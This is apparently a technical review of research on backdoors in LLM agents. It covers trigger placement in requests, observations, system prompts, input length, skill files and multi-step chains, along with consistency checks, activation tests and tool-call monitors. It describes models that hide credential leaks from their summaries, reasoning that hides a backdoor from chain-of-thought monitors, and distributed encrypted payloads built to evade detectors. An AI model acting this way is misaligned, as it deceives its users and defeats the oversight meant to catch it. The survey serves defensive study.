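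Even if an audit correctly flagged the note about the returned shoes, deleting it would leave the backdoor in the weights, and the next search that returns an Adidas pair could set it off. Deleting all of AgentPoison's records does remove the backdoor, because that attack leaves the model itself unchanged.

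## Does comparing the agent's reasoning with its actions work wherever the trigger sits?

Request filters, tool-output sanitizers and most memory audits examine the text an agent reads, whereas a consistency check tests whether the request, the agent's stated reasoning and its actions agree. It looks for the payload rather than the trigger, so in principle the trigger's location shouldn't matter. The best-known version, ReAgent, caught most attacks in its tests, but every trigger in those tests was in the user's request. Attacks triggered by an observation are probably harder to detect this way, because an agent without a backdoor also changes its plans when it reads something new.

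### How ReAgent's two checks work

Researchers first tried consistency checks on single models. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) describes one called Chain-of-Scrutiny, in which a model writes out its reasoning and checks whether it supports the answer. A backdoored model has often learned a shortcut from the trigger to the payload, so its reasoning may not support its answer.

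ReAgent, which Li and colleagues introduced in 2025 in *Your Agent Can Defend Itself against Backdoor Attacks*, applies a similar idea to agents. Its execution check compares each thought $t_i$ with the action $a_i$ that follows it:

$$\kappa_{\text{exec}}(t_i, a_i) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the action is consistent with the thought} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Its planning check runs once the task is complete. The model $\mathcal{M}$ reads the agent's thoughts and guesses what the user must have asked for, which gives a reconstructed request $q'$. The check then compares $q'$ with the real request $q$:

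$$q' = \mathcal{M}(t_1, \dots, t_n), \qquad \kappa_{\text{plan}}(q, q') = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the two requests are consistent} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

ReAgent reports a possible backdoor if either check gives 0. The agent's own model makes all these judgments, with a few worked examples in its prompt. Li and colleagues also tried standard measures of text similarity for the planning check, but these separated clean and triggered runs poorly because the reconstructed request often differs from the real one by only a few words, such as an added "Adidas".

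Li and colleagues argue that the two checks leave the attacker with a dilemma. If the payload appears only in the actions, the execution check can catch the mismatch between the actions and the thoughts. If the attacker also writes the payload into the thoughts, it should appear in the reconstructed request, where the planning check can catch it. This argument assumes that the payload looks like something the user didn't ask for, so an attacker can evade both checks with a payload that looks like a reasonable way to carry out the user's request.

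### One database request through both checks

In Li and colleagues' database example, the user asks the agent to update the salary of all full-time sales employees to 50,000. The word "update" triggers the backdoor. The agent writes a thought about changing the salaries and sends the database one command that changes them and another that deletes the same employees' records.

The execution check compares the thought with the commands and flags the deletion, which the thought doesn't mention. The planning check reconstructs the request as an instruction to change the salaries and then delete those employees. It also flags the deletion as suspicious.

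The planning check could not have found the deletion from the thoughts alone, because it doesn't appear in them. But in this step the model is prompted to infer the request from both the thoughts and the database commands. This makes the check stronger than its formula suggests, and may explain why, with GPT-3.5 Turbo, it caught action-only backdoors about as well as the execution check did.

The planning check's output in this example also contradicts itself. Its explanation describes the reconstructed request as consistent with the original, but the next line lists the deletion as suspicious. Software that used only the first statement would have passed the run.

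In a similar example with the operating-system agent, only the execution check worked. The user asked how often "error" appeared in a text file, but the agent also deleted other text files. The reconstructed request included only the counting, so the planning check found nothing wrong.

The planning check runs too late to prevent the deletion, because the employees' records have already been deleted by then. The execution check runs at every step, so it could stop the deletion if the system waited for its result before sending the commands to the database.

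### What ReAgent caught

Li and colleagues tested ReAgent on the three backdoored agents they had used to test rephrasing, all of which had triggers in the request. They poisoned half of the training data for each task to simulate an attacker with full control over training. Each cell in the table gives the ASR (here, the share of malicious behavior that escaped detection), followed by the FPR.

| Agent and backdoor | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 8B |
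|---|---|---|---|
| Database, thought-action | 4% / 8% | 6% / 7% | 10% / 6% |
| Database, action-only | 2% / 10% | 14% / 5% | 33% / 8% |
| Operating system, thought-action | 24% / 5% | 30% / 4% | 28% / 4% |
| Operating system, action-only | 44% / 5% | 47% / 6% | 24% / 3% |
| Shopping, thought-action | 12% / 17% | 16% / 24% | 37% / 16% |
| Shopping, action-only | 10% / 12% | 21% / 17% | 48% / 22% |

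ReAgent did far better than rephrasing on the same agents. It also did better than SelfCheckGPT, which has the agent respond several times and checks whether the responses agree. SelfCheckGPT missed 52% to 94% of the attacks, probably because a reliable backdoor produces the same bad action every time.

ReAgent's accuracy seems to depend on the quality of the judge. On the action-only database backdoor, it missed 2% of attacks with GPT-3.5 Turbo and 33% with Llama 3 8B. With GPT-4o on the operating-system task, the attack success rate was 12% and the false positive rate was 6%. The backdoored operating-system agents based on the smaller models, Mistral and Llama, completed only 10% to 14% of their ordinary tasks, so their mistakes as judges aren't surprising.

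When Li and colleagues tested the checks separately, each generally did best on the type of backdoor it was designed for, thought-action for the planning check and action-only for the execution check. Using both checks improved detection overall.

Asking the model to explain its judgments also helped. In one comparison, explanations lowered the attack success rate from 14% to 10% and the share of harmless runs it flagged from 38% to 6%.

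The remaining false alarms often came from small differences in wording. If a user asked for something "below $40.00" and the reconstructed request had the phrase "within my price range", the model might label the two inconsistent. ReAgent also flagged 5% to 6% of harmless runs of operating-system agents that had no backdoor.

### Payloads that agree with the request

Li and colleagues say that ReAgent has trouble detecting attacks when the malicious action fits the user's request. In their shopping backdoor, for example, a user asks for sneakers and the agent buys Adidas without considering other brands, which still satisfies the request. Yet in their tests with GPT-3.5 Turbo, ReAgent caught about 90% of these attacks, a higher rate than on the operating-system agent, where the payload deleted files.

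The paper's printed example suggests an explanation. A user asks for men's Stan Smith sneakers in size 5.5 for under $200. Before seeing any products, the agent writes that it should search for "Adidas men's Stan Smith" sneakers. The execution check finds nothing wrong at any step because the agent's actions match its thoughts. The planning check reconstructs a request for Adidas sneakers and flags "Adidas", which the user didn't type.

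ReAgent could catch this backdoor because the backdoor adds a brand name at the start, so the plan visibly differs from the request. But an added brand name is weak evidence of a backdoor. Adidas makes Stan Smiths, so a clean agent could easily have written the same search. This may partly explain why the shopping agent had the highest false-positive rates of the three, at 12% to 24%.

Even if 5% of orders triggered the action-only backdoor, fewer than 30% of ReAgent's alarms with GPT-3.5 Turbo would be correct.

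A payload that adds nothing to the request would be even harder to catch. In Yang and colleagues' translation backdoor, the agent's thought names the attacker's chosen service and its action calls that service, so the two match. The reconstructed request is still for a translation, so ReAgent would find no inconsistency.

### When the trigger is in an observation

In Yang and colleagues' Observation-Attack, the agent names Adidas only after the brand appears in its search results, which removes the clue that ReAgent found in the Stan Smith order. At step 1, the model has read only the request and its standing instructions, so a brand name that appears in neither must come from the model itself. At later steps, an observation may give the agent a good reason to name a brand, and even a clean agent eventually has to name a product, which usually has a brand. The reconstructed request could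 contain "Adidas" in a triggered run and "Puma" in a clean one, with nothing to show which choice the backdoor caused.

ReAgent's execution check compares a thought with an action, and its planning check compares the request with the agent's thoughts and commands. Neither is designed to use the observations. If a user asks for black sneakers but they are sold out and the agent picks dark gray ones, the planning check's input shows the departure from the request without the stock notice that explains it. A more lenient check would pass this run, but it would also pass more attacks.

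A better-informed check would use the whole history. *TraceGuard* (2026), a defense for reasoning models, checks whether each step of the reasoning follows logically from everything before it. For an agent, the corresponding context at step $i$ would be

$$C_i = \{q,\ ta_{<i},\ o_{<i}\}$$

This would clear the agent that bought the gray sneakers. It wouldn't catch the biased purchase, because buying an Adidas pair follows from search results that include a suitable one. To detect the bias, a defender would have to find out whether the agent would have chosen the same pair under another brand name.

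The problem is smaller when the payload clearly goes beyond the task. If an agent asked to count the files in a folder deletes them instead, the deletion conflicts with the request wherever the trigger was. The trigger's location should therefore matter most for payloads that could pass as ordinary decisions. Li and colleagues' results can't confirm this because the tests included no observation triggers.

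Newer monitors do read tool outputs. *Intent-Aware Protection for AI Agents* (2026) compares several that score complete runs from AgentDojo, a benchmark of email, banking and travel tasks. A language model given only the record of the run had an AUROC of about 84%. Adding a profile of the agent's purpose, permitted workflows and limits raised the AUROC to about 95%. AlignmentCheck, which checks a run against the user's request, reached about 91%. These results suggest that a monitor needs a description of what the agent may do as well as the user's request, but the comparison didn't include models with backdoors in their weights.

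Checking every step also creates more chances for false alarms. *AgentTracer* (2026) reports that a check of each step against the user's intent wrongly flagged 13 of 369 legitimate steps (3.5%) in 100 runs without an attack. At that rate, if the errors were independent, about half of clean 20-step runs would have at least one false flag. AgentTracer reduces this effect by attributing a suspicious action to an injection only when it can trace the action to an outside source through a chain of flagged steps.

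Backdoors in stored content can also be hard to detect by checking one step at a time. *From Prompt Injection to Persistent Control* (2026) tested agents that read poisoned files in their workspace and treated the contents as part of their task. Checks on single actions lowered the attack success rate only modestly. The best defense in the comparison, DASGuard, tracked where each piece of content came from and carried that information into later steps.

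### Can a backdoored model judge itself?

ReAgent relies on the suspect model to report its own misbehavior. Li and colleagues assume that a backdoored model can still analyze text well, because nobody would use an agent that couldn't. Their results support this assumption for the backdoors they tested.

*PeerGuard* (Fan and Li, 2025) provides further support. In its tests, two models answered the same multiple-choice question and then checked each other's reasoning against the answer. The backdoor made a model choose option C whenever the question contained "cf". The models detected about 75% to 96% of the triggered answers, even when both had the backdoor. But the backdoor was in the prompt's instructions, so the tests don't cover backdoors in the weights.

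In both studies, the payload was unrelated to judging consistency. A backdoor that deletes database rows has no obvious effect when the task is to compare two sentences. An attacker who knew about ReAgent could try to train the model to answer "consistent" whenever the trigger appears in a judging prompt. The planning check's prompt would contain the trigger because it includes the original request. Neither study tested such a backdoor.

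A defender can avoid this risk by using a different model as the judge, preferably from another developer. This requires a second trusted model and makes ReAgent less convenient. A different judge also doesn't help if the reasoning it reads leaves out the real cause of the action.

### What the stated reasoning leaves out

Reasoning can look harmless while a backdoor changes the answer. Severi, Mirza and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this in *Evading Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Through Model Poisoning*, using models with about 4 to 12 billion parameters on math problems and harmful questions. Judges that read only the reasoning had an AUROC of 44% to 55%, close to guessing. For a Gemma model, the AUROC rose to at least 92% when the judges also saw the answer.

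That supports ReAgent's approach of comparing reasoning with behavior instead of looking for suspicious reasoning. But the contradictions were obvious, such as a correct calculation followed by the answer 9999. An extra tool call in a long run may not contradict anything in the reasoning.

Questioning the model afterward was less useful. Severi and colleagues asked it follow-up questions, including whether its answer had followed from its reasoning, and gave the judges its replies along with the original reasoning. For one type of backdoor in the Gemma model, the AUROC stayed between 50% and 56%, while for another it reached about 80%, so a model's account of its own behavior is sometimes informative but not reliable.

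This check can fail even when the judge sees the final answer. In *MirageBackdoor*, Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 compare the reasoning and answers of backdoored models on four sets of questions. It caught 49% of the attacks on average but also flagged 39% of harmless responses, which is only a little better than flagging at random. On GSM8K, a set of school math problems, it caught 6%. Severi and colleagues also used GSM8K, but their judges separated clean and triggered responses almost perfectly. The gap is hard to explain because both attacks put a wrong answer after sound reasoning. It may come from differences in the judges' instructions or in how obviously wrong the answers were.

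Models without backdoors also leave influences on their decisions out of their reasoning, and the location of the influence matters. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) gave 15 open models questions along with a cue about the user's preferences, such as a political leaning. The cue was in either the user's message or a tool's output, with the same wording in both. The researchers measured how often an answer followed the cue and how often the reasoning recorded a decision to follow it.

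Their measure of hidden influence is

$$\text{UAR} = \text{CFR} \times (1 - \text{VCR})$$

CFR is the share of answers that follow the cue, and VCR is the share of those answers whose reasoning records the decision to follow it. The unverbalized adoption rate (UAR), $\text{CFR} \times (1 - \text{VCR})$, is the share of all answers that follow the cue without recording that decision in the reasoning. If 50 of 100 answers follow the cue and the reasoning records the decision in 40 of those 50, the UAR is $0.5 \times (1 - 0.8) = 10\%$.

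All 15 models recorded the decision less often when the cue came from a tool. Hidden influence was also higher for tool cues for every model, by 3 to 21 percentage points. Telling the models to name the source of each piece of information narrowed this gap for seven models but widened it for four.

Gema and colleagues also measured how much the reasoning helped a monitor detect that a model had tailored its answer. With GPT-5.6-Luna as the monitor, adding the reasoning raised the AUROC by 1 to 2 points for cues in the user's message and made no clear difference for cues in tool outputs. With the weaker GPT-4o mini as the monitor, the gain was 2 to 3 points for both kinds of cue.

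This result gives a second reason to expect difficulty with observation triggers. A judge may be unable to tell whether a new observation justifies a change of plan, and the agent may also be less likely to mention that the observation caused the change. The evidence is indirect, because these models had no backdoors and a political leaning isn't a backdoor trigger.

Many models' written reasoning may have little to do with how they reach an answer. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) reports tests on sentiment and math questions in which researchers removed one sentence of a model's reasoning at a time. For general-purpose models such as GPT-5.4, fewer than 18% of the sentences were necessary to the answer. Two models trained to reason by reinforcement learning, o4-mini and DeepSeek R1, depended more on their written reasoning.

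A defender choosing a model for a consistency check would want to know how faithful its reasoning is. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) found that no leading developer publishes a comprehensive set of faithfulness tests. Anthropic and OpenAI publish some but measure and report faithfulness differently.

### Testing what controls the action

A defender can instead test what drives an action without relying on the agent's explanation. *IDEA* (Kou, Hou and colleagues, 2026) does this for agents that read screenshots and click on buttons. It was tested on backdoored agents whose triggers appeared on the screen, and therefore in the agents' observations. The method checks single steps, not whole runs.

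IDEA assumes that a clean agent clicks where the user's instruction tells it to. It first replaces the instruction with others that name different screen elements and measures how much the model's hidden state changes. If the hidden state barely changes, the instruction may no longer determine the action. It then blurs up to four regions of the screen, one at a time. If blurring a region that the instruction doesn't mention changes the hidden state a lot, that region may be determining the action.

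IDEA compares both effects with those in similar clean steps. The value $u$ measures how unusually strong the effect of the screen region is, and $v$ measures how unusually weak the effect of the instruction is. The score combines them:

$$\rho = \sqrt{\max(u, 0)^2 + \max(v, 0)^2}$$

In one of Kou and colleagues' examples, $u$ is 1.35 and $v$ is 3.63, so the score is about 3.9. An abnormal value for either one can raise an alarm, even if the other is normal.

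Kou and colleagues tested five backdoors in a model with 3 billion parameters. With the threshold set for a false positive rate of 1%, IDEA caught between 90% and 100% of the triggered steps for each backdoor. It caught 98% and 88% on two other backdoored models that they had not used to develop the method. A language model used to judge the steps caught 48% for one backdoor and less than 3% for each of the others.

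Other attempts to protect such agents have done worse. *AgentRAE* (2026) reports that none of the defenses it tested could suppress a backdoor triggered by phone notifications. It also reports that a monitor would need to understand the user's intent to recognize the resulting actions. Kou and colleagues also cite a test of AdapAction, a backdoor whose payload varies with the app on the screen. A defense based on a language model caught 38% of those attacks, with a false positive rate of 28%.

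IDEA may have succeeded partly because the triggers it was tested on look unusual. Three of the five backdoors used an added icon, one used a banner, and one used a faint pattern over the whole screen. A simple distance measure, similar to DAN, caught more than 99% of the triggered steps for three of the five backdoors. On Yang and colleagues' shopping agent, DAN caught none of the observation triggers, even at a higher false positive rate. An icon pasted onto a screenshot probably disturbs the hidden state much more than a familiar brand name in a list of shoes. IDEA was most useful for a backdoor that made the agent click on an icon in a random position, where it caught 96% of the triggered steps and the distance measure caught 53%.

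IDEA also needs access to the model's weights and about 400 clean steps for calibration. A larger obstacle is that its basic assumption suits some tasks better than others. If a user says to click on "Settings", nothing else on the screen should decide where the agent clicks. But prices, reviews and brands should influence the agent's choice when a user asks for good black sneakers under 170 dollars. Blurring an Adidas listing could change a clean agent's decision too, so the defender would have to measure how much influence is normal before attributing any of it to a backdoor.

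## Which triggers lie outside the request, the tool outputs and the memory, or are spread over several of them?

A trigger can be in text that the operator supplies, such as the date or the user's city, which none of the checks described so far would treat as suspect. It can also be a property of the whole input, such as its length, or a combination of cues in different places. Most of these triggers evade a defense that inspects only one location. However, a trigger split into several parts seems to fail when one part is missing, which can help the defender.

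### Facts in the system prompt

The system prompt often includes facts that the agent may need. For example, the agent can't book a table for next Friday without knowing today's date. These facts are true and come from the operator, so there is no reason for a filter to flag them.

In one backdoor by Huang and colleagues, the agent transfers money when the system prompt contains a network address starting with 172.29. In others, the trigger is a city such as Reykjavik. Suppose two customers, one in Reykjavik and one in Oslo, ask a bank's agent to list last month's payments. Their requests, tool outputs and stored memories could be identical, but the agent would misbehave only for the one in Reykjavik.

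Ordinary testing could easily miss a backdoor triggered by a city, a network address or a date. A developer who tries 10,000 different requests from one office may test only one city and one network. Trying random addresses wouldn't help much either, because only one in 65,536 IPv4 addresses starts with 172.29. A date trigger is even harder to find, because tests run before that date will miss it unless the tester changes the date given to the agent. The backdoor in *SilentCall* (2026), which can use a date as its trigger, fired on at least 99.6% of requests where the trigger was present.

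The operator fully controls this text, so a tester could repeat the same request with many cities, addresses and dates and compare what the agent does. The operator could also supply less detail, such as a country instead of a city. Huang and colleagues tested neither idea and studied fine-tuning as a remedy instead.

A consistency check might also catch the money transfer, because the customer didn't ask for one.

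### Input length as a trigger

Huang and colleagues also built backdoors that respond to the language of a text or to a formal style, so no single word is the trigger. Wen, Russinovich and colleagues (2026), in *MetaBackdoor*, went further and used a trigger that doesn't depend on the content at all. Their backdoor fires when the input $x$ is long enough:

$$L(x) \ge \tau$$

Here $L(x)$ is the number of tokens in the input and $\tau$ is a threshold, such as 90 tokens. Other versions respond to a range of lengths or to one exact length. In tests on four small open models that sorted news stories by topic, every version had an ASR above 96%.

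A model can learn this trigger because it processes each token together with its position, which it needs to tell "dog bites man" from "man bites dog". Wen and colleagues confirmed this by changing the position numbers but not the text. They took inputs of 30 to 60 tokens, well below the 90-token threshold, and spaced the position numbers farther apart. The model gave the attacker's answer 82% of the time when the spacing was doubled and 100% of the time when it was tripled. With normal spacing, it gave that answer 24% of the time, about as often as the answer was correct.

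ONION, the filter that deletes words that don't fit, had no trigger word to find. At three increasingly aggressive settings, it shortened 100-token inputs to an average of 98.4, 95.8 and 89.9 tokens, and the ASR fell from 100% to 98.9%, 95.8% and 90.5%. Wen and colleagues attribute the drop to deletions that happened to push some inputs below the length threshold. The drop may have been small because the learned threshold is not sharp, so inputs slightly too short can also set off the backdoor.

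Another defense, STRIP, worked partly by accident. It mixes an input with random texts and checks whether the model's answer varies. A backdoored model tends to keep giving the attacker's answer, so little variation is a sign of a backdoor. Each random text added about 60 tokens, which pushed inputs of 65 to 70 tokens far above the 90-token threshold, and the backdoored model's answers hardly varied. Inputs of 25 to 34 tokens often stayed below the threshold, and its answers varied about as much as a clean model's. BAIT, which scans a model for outputs that an attacker may have planted, didn't detect the backdoor.

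Length triggers matter particularly for agents because their context grows as they work. Wen and colleagues simulated this with a chat model that had learned to email a conversation to an attacker once the conversation became long. The user typed no trigger, and each message was harmless. The model wrote the malicious email call in 1% of conversations below 500 tokens, 37% of those between 500 and 700, and 78% of those above 700.

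In an agent, every request, observation and recalled memory would add to the total token count, so none of them alone would contain the trigger. However, a threshold of 700 tokens would be a poor choice for an attacker, because many agents exceed it with their instructions and tool descriptions alone, and the backdoor would fire in almost every test. An attacker would need a much higher threshold, which the study didn't test.

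Wen and colleagues point out that defenders can look for this trigger once they know about it. A tester could give the model inputs with similar meanings but different lengths and watch for a sudden change in behavior. Testing an agent this way would require some very long runs, which cost more than short ones.

### A rule in a skill file

Operators also install skills, which are folders of instructions and scripts that an agent opens when a task calls for them. *ElasticBack* (Sui, Qin and colleagues, 2026) cites an audit that found severe security problems in 13.4% of 3,984 skills shared online. The paper's own attack adds a rule to a skill's instruction file that tells the agent to run a malicious script, which comes with the skill, when a request contains a certain phrase. The attack leaves the model unchanged. The trigger is in the request, but it has no effect without the rule.

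Sui and colleagues tested the attack on Claude Code, a coding agent, with four models. They used three payloads, with 50 skills for each. One payload stole secrets, one ran unauthorized commands and one altered results. The false-trigger rate is the share of harmless requests that set off the script.

| Model | ASR | False-trigger rate |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 96–98% | 0–2% |
| MiniMax-M3 | 96–98% | 0% |
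| GPT-5.4 | 82–94% | 0–2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72–76% | 20–24% |

They then tried three defenses on the GLM-5.2 version. A perplexity detector looked for unnatural text in the skill file or the trigger phrase. A language model judge checked the skill file for hidden malicious instructions. Behavioral monitoring ran each skill on a harmless request and watched for the payload. The table shows the share of attacks that each defense failed to stop.

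| Defense | Stealing secrets | Running commands | Altering results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity detection | 82% | 86% | 86% |
| Model judge | 78% | 54% | 74% |
| Behavioral monitoring | 100% | 98% | 98% |

The judge did best but still missed more than half of the attacks. It could read the rule, but the rule gave the script a harmless name and a plausible purpose. The judge reviewed only the instruction file, so a defender who also inspected the script might do better. Sui and colleagues don't report how often the judge or the perplexity detector flagged clean skills, so the detection rates are hard to interpret.

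The detection rate of behavioral monitoring follows from the false-trigger rate. If the payload runs on 2% of harmless requests, a monitor that tries one harmless request per skill catches 2% of attacks. On Claude Sonnet 4.6, the same monitor would presumably have caught 20% to 24% of attacks.

More varied testing would probably help on GLM-5.2 too. When Sui and colleagues ran each poisoned skill on 20 other tasks, the false-trigger rate rose to between 12% and 16%. If false triggers were independent, 20 harmless runs at the 12% rate would expose about nine in ten poisoned skills. The true share is probably lower, because some skills may produce many false triggers and others none.

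*SkillTrojan* describes an attack that splits encrypted malicious code across several harmless-looking skill calls and reassembles it when a trigger appears.

### Triggers that need several cues in order

A trigger can require more than one condition. Wen and colleagues built a backdoor that fired only when a long input started with "cf". In *Chain-of-Trigger*, Qiu, Ma and colleagues (2025) spread the conditions over successive steps of an agent's run, in both the request and the observations.

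They put the backdoor in the weights of shopping agents and tested it in WebShop, the simulated store that Yang and colleagues also used. The payload is to buy the most expensive item. The first trigger, $\tau_1$, is the meaningless token "tq" in the request $q$. It makes the agent take a first wrong action, which leads to a page with the second trigger, $\tau_2$. The second wrong action leads to a page with the third trigger, $\tau_3$. The agent should take the last wrong action only if

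$$\tau_1 \in q, \qquad \tau_2 \in o_1, \qquad \tau_3 \in o_2$$

where $o_1$ and $o_2$ are the first two observations. If a cue is missing, the agent has learned to return to the user's task.

With the full chain, the attack success rate (ASR) was between 95% and 100% at every step on four text models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The next table shows how often the models took the third wrong action when they saw only some of the cues.

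| Cues present at the third step | Share of runs with the wrong action |
|---|---|
| All three | 95–100% |
| Request token and first page cue | 0–1% |
| Request token and second page cue | 0–1% |
| Both page cues, no request token | 0–1% |
| Second page cue only | 0–4% |
| Request token only, first page cue only, or none | 0% |

This backdoor is hard to find by testing one location at a time. A tester who varies the products in the search results but leaves the request clean would see normal shopping. A tester who puts odd words in the request would have to try "tq" to see anything wrong. Even then, if the test used fixed, harmless search results, the agent would take one wrong action and then return to the task. Only a test with both "tq" and realistic pages would show the whole payload.

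The same results suggest that removing any one cue would disable the backdoor, though Qiu and colleagues didn't test this as a defense. The request token looks like the easiest cue to remove, because ONION is good at finding meaningless tokens like "tq". Without that token, the two page cues almost never set off the last action. The page cues are words from product listings, so a tool-output sanitizer would be unlikely to delete them.

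Attackers could make the request cue harder to remove by using an ordinary word. Another version of the backdoor used "exactly" as the first trigger and worked just as well. A different version, with "cf" as the first trigger, depended less on the full chain, and the last action still followed in about 20% of runs in which the third cue was missing.

Breaking the chain also doesn't guarantee that the agent returns to the user's task. When Llama 3.1 8B received the request token and the second page cue without the first page cue, it never took the malicious action, but it returned to the task in only 57% of those runs.

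Checking for a drop in ordinary performance might not reveal this backdoor. AgentLM-7B completed 38% of its normal shopping tasks before any further training, 56% after training on clean data, and 68% after training with the backdoor, so a developer who chose between these versions by task success would have picked the backdoored one. Qiu and colleagues attribute the gain to the poisoned examples that taught the agent to recover from a broken chain. Qwen3-8B, however, did worse with the backdoor (10%) than with clean training (18%).

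### Payload fragments in several agents' observations

In *Chain-of-Trigger*, a single agent sees every cue. Some systems divide a task among several agents, and an attacker can then divide the payload too. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Collaborative Shadows*, demonstrated this with a manager agent that assigns work to specialized agents. (Zhu is also the first author of *DemonAgent*.)

The attacker controls some of the tools, but no agent's model has a backdoor. When an agent calls one of these tools, the tool returns the correct result followed by an encrypted fragment of malicious code. The fragment contains no instruction, and the agent carries on with its work. No agent ever holds the full payload. After the run, the attacker's software collects the fragments from the agents' memories, decrypts them and runs the code if the set is complete.

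The attack succeeded in 95% to 100% of runs on five models, including GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and in 51% to 77% on a set of harder tasks. It also needs a specially written request that steers one of the agents to the tool that handles the sensitive data. With ordinary requests, it almost never succeeded. An attacker therefore has to control several tools, the software that reassembles the code and the request, which is far more than most attacks in this field require. Zhu and colleagues did not test defenses.

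A check on one observation has only one fragment, so it can't reconstruct the code. *When Local Monitors Miss Compositional Harm* (2026) reports that a monitor can judge every step correctly and still miss this kind of attack if each fragment looks harmless on its own. A stronger single-step classifier didn't help. Showing the monitor the whole run wasn't enough unless it could also put the payload into a form that revealed the harm.

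### How early a monitor can recognize such a run

A defender may be able to stop the run after noticing a single fragment of the payload, without reconstructing the rest. In *Early Detection of Distributed Backdoors in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Fernandez Arias, Mistry and colleagues (2026) tested how soon a monitor can do this. They rebuilt the attack with a manager and three other agents, and divided the payload into four fragments. The agents searched a database in one environment and looked up weather, news and geographic data in the other.

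They recorded 2,082 runs, averaging 14 steps each, on five open models with 3 to 35 billion parameters. No fragment appeared in 1,101 runs. At least one appeared in the other 981, and the attack succeeded in 428 of those. The success rate ranged from 14.5% on Qwen2.5 7B to 72.1% on Gemma 4 26B, well below the rates that Zhu and colleagues reported.

The main detector is a set of small decision trees that score the run so far after each step. It uses statistics of the tool outputs, and one of the most useful is Shannon entropy:

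$$H = -\sum_c p_c \log_2 p_c$$

Here $p_c$ is the fraction of the text's characters that are $c$. Entropy is high when a text uses many characters about equally often. Ordinary English has an entropy of roughly 4 bits per character, whereas encrypted data in the attack's 64-character format approaches 6.

The detector flagged 99.5% of the successful attacks, with a median of 12 steps left in the run. Since the attacker's software assembles the code only after the run, the operator would have had time to stop the attack. The false positive rate was about 1% on runs without fragments but 27.6% on all runs that ended safely, including 553 in which fragments appeared but the attack failed. The two rates imply that the detector flagged about 80% of those 553 runs. Most operators would want to know about a failed attack, so the 1% better indicates how often the detector would raise an alarm for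 no reason.

General-purpose safety monitors did badly because the agents behaved normally. AgentDoG, a model trained to recognize unsafe agent behavior, flagged 92% of all runs. Two small language models were also asked to judge the runs. One labeled nearly all of them safe, and the other labeled most of them unsafe.

The detector did not need the whole run. Fernandez Arias and colleagues compared it with one that reads only the current observation, setting both to a false-positive rate of about 1% on runs without fragments. They also rewrote the fragments in the recorded runs as ordinary English words to remove the unusual characters. The table shows the share of successful attacks that each version caught.

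| What the detector uses | Encrypted fragments | Fragments disguised as words |
|---|---|---|
| Run so far, including text length | 99.3% | 65.2% |
| Run so far, without text length | 99.5% | 44.4% |
| Current observation, including text length | 100% | 77.8% |
| Current observation, without text length | 93.7% | 30.4% |

A simple statistical check on each tool output, such as an entropy check, would have been enough to detect encrypted fragments, because it doesn't depend on what the text means. A sanitizer that looks for instructions would probably not remove them. The GPT-4o auditor in *DemonAgent* had a similar weakness, since it missed encoded strings it couldn't interpret.

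Every version did much worse against disguised fragments. Reading the earlier steps helped only when the detectors couldn't use text length, and even then, for most models, only in the database environment. The disguised fragments were also easier to study than a real attack would be, because the researchers edited old recordings instead of rerunning the agents, which might react differently to a string of stray English words in their search results.

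The detector also depended heavily on the environment. After training on the weather, news and geography runs, a version that did not use text length caught almost none of the attacks in the database runs at its fixed cutoff. It still ranked most attacks above most safe runs (AUROC 86%), but the cutoff was wrong for database text. A defender would need to recalibrate the detector for each new set of tools.

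The early warning helps only if the operator can stop the attacker's software from reading the agents' memories after the run. If the fragments could assemble and run themselves while the agents were still working, the operator might have no time to act. Fernandez Arias and colleagues did not test such an attack.

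## Can a check on tool calls or on the model's weights ignore the trigger's location?

A defender can inspect an agent's tool calls before they run or examine the model's weights before deployment, and neither check requires knowing where a trigger will appear. In the most detailed test so far, a monitor on tool calls caught every data leak, but every leak used the same command. Checks on the weights have found some planted backdoors, usually with help that a real defender wouldn't have.

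### A leak that the agent's reply never mentions

The test comes from *SilentCall*, which studies coding agents whose publisher has put a backdoor in the weights. The trigger is a date in 2026 in the system prompt. When the date is present, the agent makes the tool call the user's task needs and adds a second that uploads credentials from the user's machine to the attacker's storage.

The researchers built the backdoor into models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. It fired on at least 99.6% of triggered requests and at most 0.6% of others. When it fired, the model made the correct legitimate call along with the malicious one 95% to 97% of the time, so the user's task went ahead as normal.

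When the backdoored models used their most likely wording, none of their replies mentioned the upload. An unmodified model given the same call and result mentioned it in more than 90% of its replies, so the backdoored models must have learned to leave it out. The training didn't reward silence, but the poisoned conversations kept their original replies, which were written before anyone inserted the malicious call. A user who has stopped reviewing each call and reads only the agent's summary would therefore see no sign of the leak.

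### Screening every tool call

The *SilentCall* monitor checks each call before it runs, in two stages. First, a small classifier reads the tool's name and arguments and labels the call safe, warning or critical. The researchers trained it on 11,671 labeled calls, none of which contained the payload. Second, a language model acting as judge reads the conversation and decides whether a critical call serves the user's request. For a call $a$ and a conversation $h$, the monitor blocks the call if

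$$C(a) = \text{critical} \quad \text{and} \quad J(h, a) = \text{unwarranted}$$

where $C$ is the classifier's label and $J$ is the judge's verdict. Since $C$ depends only on the call, moving the trigger from the system prompt to a search result can't change the label, as long as the agent makes the same call. The judge's verdict could change, because the judge also reads the conversation.

The researchers tested several versions on 10,007 shell commands, of which 3,181 were malicious.

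| Monitor | Malicious calls caught | FPR | Calls sent to the judge | Average time per call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier alone | 100% | 16.35% | 0% | 4 ms |
| Judge with 2 billion parameters, critical calls only | 100% | 1.73% | 42.9% | 520 ms |
| Same judge, warning and critical calls | 100% | 4.45% | 63.2% | 764 ms |
| GPT-5 nano as judge, critical calls only | 100% | 0.67% | 42.9% | 1,990 ms |
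| Judge with 0.8 billion parameters, critical calls only | 99.94% | 0.73% | 42.9% | 658 ms |

They recommend the second version. It should be faster in real use than in the test, where almost a third of the calls were malicious and all of those went to the judge. If nearly every call were legitimate, the classifier would send about 16% to the judge, and the average delay would be about 200 ms.

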